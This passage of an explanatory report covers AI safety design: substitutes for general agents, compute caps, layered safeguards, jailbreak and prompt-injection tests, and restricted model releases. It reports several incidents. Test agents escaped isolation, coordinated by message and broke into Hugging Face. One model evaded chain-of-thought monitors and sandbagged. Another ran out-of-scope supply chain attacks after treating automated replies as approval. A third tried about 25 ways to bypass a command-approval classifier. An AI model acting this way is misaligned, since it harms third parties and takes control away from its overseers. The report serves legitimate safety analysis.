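Instead of removing a capability from a general model, a developer can substitute a smaller model or a different kind of system that doesn't need the capability. Three well-known proposals recommend substitutes for general-purpose AI agents, based on arguments rather than measurements. All three mainly address loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. A substitute that prevents loss of control may do nothing to stop people from deliberately misusing AI.

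### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected developers to build many AI systems that each provide a service, such as translating a book or driving a car. He questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that can do everything and keeps improving itself. Because one of the services would be developing new services, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, without any single system having to do it all.

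Drexler's safety argument depends on tasks having limits. Researchers worry that an agent with almost any lasting goal would benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because both help it reach the goal. His counterexample is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. A more intelligent version would translate better, but its task would be no larger, so planning to gather resources would waste effort. Developers could also limit each service by controlling its size, the information it receives and what it retains, without understanding how it works inside.

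Drexler's proposal narrows a system's task without necessarily narrowing its knowledge. He points out that a car's software may respond badly to a child chasing a ball if it was trained only on data from roads, where this is rare, and not from playgrounds, where it is common. He therefore wants broadly trained components with bounded tasks. A service could contain extensive knowledge of virology and still fit his model.

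Drexler's design would remove the hazard of an agent with open-ended goals but leave the hazard of dangerous knowledge. He acknowledges that criminals could use the services, that developers could use them to build the agents he hopes to make unnecessary, and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

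*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), objects that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. On the post's reading, the report suggested that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Many companies instead build a service by fine-tuning a general model or just giving it instructions. The service is narrow as a product, but its weights still hold most of the general model's knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* nevertheless applies the services model to large language models, and still treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. That may be a good description of how companies organise AI, but it doesn't make the components narrower.

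### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains the world without acting in it. They describe agency as intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and claim that an AI must have all three to threaten loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities. Unlike a chess program trained to win, one trained only to estimate who will win has no goal in this sense.

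One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data it has seen, and gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

If two theories explain the data equally well but one takes three more bits to write down, the longer one gets an eighth as much weight. The other part of the system answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to these weights. If one of two equally weighted theories predicts that a proposed action will cause a disaster and the other predicts no harm, the system reports a 50 percent chance of disaster. A model trained in the usual way might settle on the theory that predicts no harm and report a chance close to zero.

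Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including lies and self-interested arguments. A Scientist AI would record the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as something a particular person claimed, and separately estimate how likely it is to be true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, so it does not favour predictions that steer events. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to understate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and very few possible predictors do that.

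If errors are independent, a disaster becomes less likely as the number of wrong answers it requires grows. In a simplified case with 30 questions and an even chance of error on each, all 30 answers would be wrong about once in a billion times. But a single gap in the training data could cause all 30 errors at once. The proof by Bengio and colleagues covers hidden aims but excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and it rests on assumptions about how training behaves. The step that sorts claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm, so nobody can yet test the full design. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only in specific fields, with theories short enough for a small network to write.

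They also say that the design does not prevent misuse. Someone could ask a Scientist AI how to build a biological weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They propose having the Scientist AI estimate the harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the estimate is too high. This is an active safeguard, and with it switched off, the system could still answer the weapons question, perhaps better than today's models. The proposal is meant to remove dangerous tendencies, but it needs a lot of dangerous knowledge to work, because a system can't predict the harm from a pathogen it knows nothing about.

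A Scientist AI could also guard other AIs. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and a Scientist AI predicts the consequences. The paper still recommends independent checks and operational controls around the predictor.

### Tool AI and limits on computing

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the main danger comes from combining all three. He wants governments to prevent systems that do so at superhuman levels, and developers to build "Tool AI" instead. Such a tool could be excellent at designing drugs but unable to run a company on its own.

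To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computing power developers may use to train and run a model. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could write the limits into law and have manufacturers build them into the hardware. The essay's online edition, Keep the Future Human, describes a governor that stops a model from running above a set speed, and cryptographic proof of how much computing a training run used. Aguirre would also add strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, with exemptions for more limited ones.

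The two caps are different kinds of measure by the engineers' standards. If a training cap works, it eliminates the hazard, because the more powerful model never exists. A speed governor restrains an existing model, so it is closer to an interlock on a reactor. Neither cap is aimed at a tool with a dangerous speciality. Aguirre accepts that powerful tools would be disruptive and need careful management, but he thinks people could govern those risks as they do those of other powerful technologies.

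### Why tools turn into agents

A practical weakness of tool AI is that a tool and an agent may differ by only one step. Both work out the best action, but the tool displays it and the agent carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that users will keep adding that step because they gain from it.

Part of Gwern's argument is about speed. Suppose an AI spends nine minutes on a task and a person then spends one minute approving the result. An AI that is a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten minutes to just over one, nearly all of it spent on approval. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of the total time a company can save by dropping the approval. People may also stop contributing anything useful. He describes chess contests between teams made up of both humans and programs, in which the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about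 2007, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that can't. And an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

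This second argument is narrower than it seems. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as a kind of action, but a developer can allow that without giving the system an email account. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, this kind of choice adds intelligence but hardly any affordances. The argument about declining to act also concerns performance, and an agent that can choose not to delete a database is still more hazardous than a tool that can't delete it.

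The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, says companies are making their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. OpenAI's work on models that run for long periods fits this. Even a cautious user may end up turning a tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the available resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

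One proponent, Drexler, replies that customers, companies and armies want services, and that no practical need requires an agent with open-ended goals. This answers some of Gwern's examples, such as the passenger who wants to arrive without driving. A car that drives itself to one address does act, but it provides a bounded service. The reply doesn't answer the case of an owner who wants as much money as possible, and Drexler himself says that people who build money-maximising systems would pose especially hard problems.

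Bengio and colleagues argue that science doesn't need agents, because a system can design good experiments from probabilities alone. They expect companies to build agents anyway, which is one reason they offer their system as a guard. Aguirre relies on law to restrain the market, and the online edition of Keep the Future Human adds that tool AI under caps would still be an enormous industry. His is the only answer that doesn't depend on developers preferring tools, but governments would have to agree on the caps and enforce them.

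### Narrow systems can be hazardous

The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained come close to the ideal tool. They have no goals, take no actions and cover only proteins, so they pose almost no risk of loss of control. But the researchers warn that people could misuse such models to help design dangerous new pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models, and these models are easier to train, share and modify than a leading general model because they are small.

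A narrow system is inherently safer against misuse only if its field is harmless, as it is for a program that plays chess or schedules appointments but not for a model of viral proteins.

Narrow systems can be useful where the task has clear rules and a clear score. Aguirre notes that they already beat people at Go, chess, poker and drone racing. These successes are weak evidence of how well they would do office work, where the request changes every time and a narrow system meets cases that its developers left out. A fair comparison for office work would give a narrow system and a general one the same real cases, including unusual ones, and count the errors that someone has to correct.

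### Size is a weak measure of hazard

Smaller models are appealing because parameters are easy to count. If a model's size limited its danger, as a chemical tank's does, a regulator could cap parameter counts without examining each model.

Experiments on data filtering show the problem with relying on a model's size, which limits how much the model can learn but doesn't determine what it learns. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models were the same size, and each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Yet only the unfiltered model had learned much dangerous biology.

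Small models can also hold a lot of knowledge. The original 14-billion-parameter model in *Mark, Don't Erase* answered most of the WMDP biology questions correctly. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU. A limit on parameter count would have to be very low to exclude that knowledge.

Training compute reflects both a model's size and how much text it was trained on, but it is not a reliable guide to capability either. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Developers can improve a model with better data and fine-tuning as well as with a larger training run.

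They can also use more computing power when running the model. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 60 independent attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This is a good reason to cap the computing used to run models as well as to train them, as Aguirre proposes. However, a cap on speed would hinder someone running a million copies at once but hardly affect a patient attacker who needs 60 attempts.

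Compute is still somewhat useful as a warning sign. When developers use the same data and methods, larger models generally learn more, as the larger unfiltered models did in the filtering experiments. A regulator could reasonably use compute to decide which models to examine first, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the compute threshold is safe.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Even a cap set at the right level would become too loose over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows a model that would have needed *C* × *g*^*t* operations when the cap began. The table shows this for a cap of 10²⁶ operations at two assumed rates.

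| Years after the cap | Equivalent at the start, if efficiency doubles yearly | Equivalent at the start, if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 27 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 32 × 10²⁶ | 243 × 10²⁶ |

Suppose a dangerous capability needs ten times as much computing as the cap allows. If efficiency doubles every year, the capability will fit under the cap after about 3.3 years. If efficiency triples every year, it will fit after about 2.1 years. To prevent this, the regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ within three years.

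A fixed cap on computing would still slow progress. If developers without a cap increased their computing fourfold each year while efficiency tripled, their effective computing would grow by a factor of 12 a year and reach a thousandfold increase in under three years. With computing held at the cap, the same increase would take more than six. Real improvements won't be this steady, and may be faster for some abilities than others.

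Lowering the cap far enough to block small hazardous models could also block larger, less hazardous ones. By the same rule of thumb, training the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the cap in the table. A cap low enough to prevent that model would also have prevented O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language model, which used about four times as much computing and contained hardly any dangerous biological knowledge.

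## How layered safeguards are ranked and how they have held

Most leading AI developers train a general model and put safeguards around it, rather than capping the model or replacing it with narrower ones. Process safety engineers use safeguards too, but they first ask which hazards they can remove, and they trust some kinds of safeguard more than others. AI developers' publications show whether they follow the same order, and tests and accidents show how much following it matters.

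### What developers say they use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists the protections that large developers use or are researching. The Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The summary groups 18 examples into five families, but the table sorts them by the engineers' levels.

| Level | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Filtering training data; distilling a model that lacks the capability | 2 |
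| Passive | Unlearning; fine-tuning on examples of refusal; RLHF; training on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles; permissions and sandboxes | 5 |
| Active | Content filters; general models prompted to act as classifiers; purpose-trained classifiers; probes that read a model's internal activity; mechanisms that block an answer or end a session | 5 |
| Procedural | Verifying users; tiers of access; staged release; sharing information; supporting outside defenders; reporting and early warning | 6 |

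Some of these placements are debatable. The Forum groups unlearning with filtering, but the retraining experiments suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. A sandbox, which is a closed computing environment for running a model's actions, counts as passive because its limits apply whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Never connecting a tool would be inherent for the product. Even if unlearning and sandboxing were both moved to the top row, that row would contain only four of the 18.

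The Forum writes that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations" because they can implement and assess these more reliably. Counting examples of each kind of mitigation doesn't show how much developers depend on it. The Forum treats filtering as one layer among several, partly because a model may work out what the filter removed by combining harmless pieces of information.

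The companies' safety frameworks, in which they commit to precautions as their models improve, have a similar emphasis. According to the Forum, a company typically tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Kletz objected to much the same sequence in the design of chemical plants.

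*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The shared elements include conditions for halting deployment or development, timetables for testing, and internal and external oversight. These are procedural, because they work only if people at the company do what they promised. Halting development would have an inherent effect, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist, but the commitment to halt applies only until the safeguards are ready.

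The three companies' specific measures are also mostly guards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model with Astra's cyber skills could lead to severe harm either because criminals use it or because it takes unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes responses that leave these skills in place, including encrypting the weights, monitoring all tool use, and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely.

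The Forum's examples from Anthropic are the company's classifiers and a report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 model. That report sets operating requirements that Anthropic must keep meeting for the safeguards to stay effective, much like a plant's maintenance schedule. Google has a method for testing whether a model has the stealth and situational awareness it would need to evade monitoring. Showing that a model lacks these abilities is an inability argument, but Google uses it to support a guard, since a monitor is more trustworthy if the model can't fool it.

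### A hierarchy that puts the model fourth

McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, have proposed a tentative hierarchy for AI that makes this preference explicit. They rank engineered controls outside the model first and changes inside the model fourth, because engineers struggle to show that changes inside a model work.

The University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* gives similar advice for AI in physical systems such as self-driving vehicles. It recommends starting with strong mechanisms, such as "verifiable engineered controls", and backing them up with weaker ones, such as human monitoring, where the strong ones are not enough.

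Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot. An engineer can fit a mechanical governor that limits the robot to walking pace, and can test the governor without understanding the network. The engineer could instead retrain the network to drive gently. The robot might then drive gently on every test route, but nobody could tell from the weights how it would drive on an unfamiliar street.

The York hierarchy seems to reverse the order used in process safety, because it starts with equipment, whereas chemical engineers change the material or the process first and add equipment afterwards. It therefore seems to give up the main advantage of removing a hazard, which is that safety doesn't depend on safeguards working.

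The case for calling it a sound adaptation is that engineers trust removal because they can verify it. They can check that a tank is empty, but the unlearning experiments show how easily a test for a missing capability can give the wrong answer. If engineers rank measures by how confidently they can verify them, a governor should rank above a change to billions of weights. Hendershot also allowed that the usual order has exceptions.

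The second argument seems stronger for physical systems. The governor even counts as inherently safer design if "the system" means the whole robot, because a slow robot has less energy to hurt anyone. But a model that explains how to make a pathogen has no motor whose speed could be limited. If the developer publishes the weights, downloaded copies also lack the external controls on the developer's servers and keep only the changes made inside the model.

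The York reasoning also supports common AI practice less than it may appear to. A classifier sits outside the model it protects, but it is usually a neural network trained on examples, and its developers can't inspect its weights for gaps either. It therefore can't be verified as a governor can. A company that relies mainly on classifiers has moved away from the chemical engineers' order without gaining the verifiability that McDermid and colleagues wanted in exchange.

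### Why three guards can be worth little more than one

People usually respond to doubts about any single safeguard by adding more. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Guards may also fail together for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. At Bhopal several safeguards were out of use on the same night, and a plant that lets one lapse is more likely to let the others lapse too. Let *c* be the probability of a shared cause that defeats all three guards, and *q* the probability that a guard fails by itself when there is no such cause. Then:

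- one guard fails with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*
- all three fail with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³

In the table, each guard still fails one time in ten, and only the shared portion changes.

| Share of each guard's failures that come from the shared cause | All three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in about 510 |
| 10 percent | 1 in about 93 |
| 50 percent | 1 in about 20 |
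| 90 percent | 1 in about 11 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, the chance that all three guards fail nearly doubles. At 10 percent, the three guards protect slightly less well than two independent ones would. Testing each guard separately can't reveal the problem, because each guard fails one time in ten in every row of the table. Developers have to attack the guards together to find it, and the Forum recommends both kinds of test.

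The Forum notes that the classifier screening a model can be "another instance of the same model". That copy has the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge, so if the model misses an obscure dangerous request, the copy probably will too. A developer with three such layers may assume its system belongs in the top row of the table when it belongs near the bottom.

A copy of the model is still useful as a guard because it judges whether a finished answer is harmful, which is often easier than writing one. But a guard that works differently adds more protection. A fixed rule that searches for forbidden patterns doesn't share the model's errors in interpreting text, though it misses subtle harms. Human reviewers make different mistakes from both, but they can check only a small fraction of the traffic.

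Attackers can also keep trying. Even if safeguards fail only once in a thousand attempts on average, about 700 separate attempts give an even chance of at least one success. In a chemical plant, a rare combination of faults usually arises by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

### What tests of classifiers and monitors have found

Safeguards have improved. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method that works on many different requests, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

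Several hours is an obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a determined group. That figure also reflects what people could do with the methods of the time. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Forum reports that Anthropic's purpose-trained classifiers held off universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. This is good evidence that the classifiers resist the methods those testers used, but weaker evidence that they would resist the automated technique, which the testers didn't have.

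Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's system card reports that the share of these attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra, which made failures about 18 times rarer. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once about 98 percent of the time before Astra and about 19 percent of the time with it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success with Astra would be about 88 percent.

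A stricter guard also stops more legitimate users, and because dangerous requests are rare, the harmless requests it blocks can outnumber the dangerous ones. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will block about 1,000 harmless requests, more than ten for every dangerous one it catches. Those users can at least rephrase or appeal, whereas removing the capability would take it from everyone who needs it. OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones, so developers can sometimes improve both.

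Guards also add to the cost of running a model for as long as it is in use. The Forum says that prompting a language model to check every input takes computing power and delays the answer. A smaller checker costs less to run but may be less accurate. Probes add very little delay, but developers usually have to retrain them for each new model. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

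Monitoring may also become less dependable as models improve. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

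OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They still matter for inability arguments, which depend on a model doing its best on capability tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. The main protection left was the isolation of the test environment, with security monitoring behind it.

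The isolation failed when models working as agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while searching for solutions to the test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

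Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs from its agents and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

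On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

In the engineers' terms, the passive barrier failed, but the active one worked, raising an alarm in June, two weeks before the break-in. The procedural step then failed because the people who received the alarm let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

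The incident also shows that attempts designers expect to be separate can become linked. OpenAI ran the agents on separate tasks, but they found a way to leave each other messages and share what they learned, so agents could use weaknesses found in other runs. OpenAI concluded that companies need several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust.

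Some of the danger came from the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer.

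An engineer looking for an inherently safer test would therefore consider dropping the apparently impossible tasks and shortening the runs. Both changes would give the models fewer reasons and opportunities to leave the assigned task, without making them less skilled. OpenAI would lose some information, because the hardest tasks and longest runs show the upper limit of a model's ability.

OpenAI's emergency response mostly removed hazards. It blocked ExploitGym from running, took the compromised service out of the test environment, and stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Its longer-term plan relies mainly on stronger guards, including stricter isolation and more monitoring, though it also reduces its research systems' network connections.

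OpenAI argues that its customers' safeguards would have helped. It reports that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product can reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than one percent of its level in the test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run OpenAI checked. The company also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

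OpenAI obtained these preliminary results after it knew what to look for. They make it plausible that a customer's agent would have been stopped, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run in response to the June alert.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page outside analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision to let the run continue on 27 June and the repairs of early July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the human failures.

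### Astra with its classifiers off

Testers sometimes run the filters-off test in practice by switching off a model's guards. AISI did this with Astra before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

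AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking a person before acting is a procedural safeguard, but no person was answering Astra's requests.

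The experiment's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concludes only that the model might try the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and the company restricts who can use Astra's full cyber abilities.

The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may break rules less often in ordinary work but get further when it does, since completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination. The settings also differed, and coding tasks may offer few opportunities for an attack. Either way, a developer can't infer from better alignment scores in one setting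 how much harm the model could do in another with its classifiers off.

AISI had an incident of its own in 2026. It ran seven models through cyber exercises 122 times with the developers' classifiers off and internet access on, to match what a capable attacker would have. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them away from AISI's other systems, not from the internet. AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply chain attack.

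The capabilities that safeguards restrict have kept growing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) described AISI's tests on a simulated company network that specialists had built to resist attack. With safeguards disabled, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the protected part in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra.

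The test network was less protected than those of many real companies. It had automated security software, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

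## Releases in which developers withheld or reduced a capability

A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep a model from the public, or try to make it less capable before release. Developers did one or the other in five well-known releases between 2019 and 2026. Most of these releases restricted who could use a capability but left it in the model. Only one clearly removed anything, and its developer put part of it back within weeks.

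### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller, less capable version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence could mean that the precaution worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. Some academics complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's warnings without the model. OpenAI had the full model throughout, so it delayed public access without removing the hazard.

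Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training images for version 2.0 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each image was unsafe, and the company discarded any image that scored above 10 percent. Users soon complained that the model drew people badly, and Stability AI accepted that the strict threshold had also excluded many harmless pictures of people. About two weeks after version 2.0, it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised to 98 percent.

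Users also complained that they could no longer imitate named artists, and many blamed the filter. But version 2.0's new text encoder, the part that interprets the user's request, probably explains most of that loss. Because the developer introduced both changes at once, outsiders can't easily tell how much capability the filter removed. The filter also did nothing to prevent misuse of version 1.5, which anyone could still download and many people kept using.

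### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cyber skills as the main reason, and Anthropic says these skills arose from general improvements. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, on terms that limit them to security work. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

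Limiting a model to trusted users still leaves those users exposed to its hazards, including accidents. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first such review. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes a coding task during which the classifier that approved the model's commands stopped working. Over about 70 exchanges, Mythos Preview tried roughly 25 ways of running commands without approval. It finally tried, and failed, to save a permanent workaround in the user's settings.

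Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary from the start, and said it would release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards. In May it thought no company had such safeguards. Later in 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Anthropic had delayed the capability's release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

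### Whether the delay bought time for repairs

Supporters of the restriction argue that it lets defenders repair software before attackers get equally capable models. This works only if defenders finish the repairs before Anthropic's rivals catch up, which the company expected them to do within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. The clearest evidence that the programme led to repairs comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The update gives no total for repairs by the other partners, but it says several were issuing patches much faster than usual.

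Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, though sometimes less severe than the model thought | 1,587 |
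| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. The share was lower across all severities, where Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

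Anthropic says the number of patches is low partly because many reports were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, and because it may have missed unannounced patches. It also accepts that the low number reflects a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

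The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had patches, and objected that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic can't fully answer this in public, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial answer, Anthropic (2026) publishes a code on its dashboard for each finding, computed from the full report. Once the report is public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company hasn't changed the report since it published the code. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the code whether the flaw is serious.

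The number of patches rose to 421 in a later version of the dashboard cited by VulnCheck, a security company. But VulnCheck adds that Anthropic had reported less than 10 percent of its findings to maintainers. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. The patch count is probably more reliable than the larger figures, because a patch means that a maintainer changed the software.

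The backlog is also a hazard, because Anthropic holds descriptions of many unrepaired flaws, and a thief who copied them would not need a model to find the flaws. Kletz's advice to keep stocks small applies here. A developer could search for flaws only as fast as people can repair them. But searching more slowly would leave some flaws open to any attacker who finds them independently. VulnCheck counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were discovering some of the same flaws.

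Slow repairs make it less likely that a head start of several months is enough. They also weaken the complaint that Anthropic should have given the model to many more people, because wider access would have sent more reports to maintainers who were already overwhelmed. The complaint is stronger for companies that can fix their own code, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to act on a report. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

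Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and until they do, it can show attackers where the flaw is. The published figures don't show how many computers became safer or whether attacks decreased.

### Claude Opus 4.7

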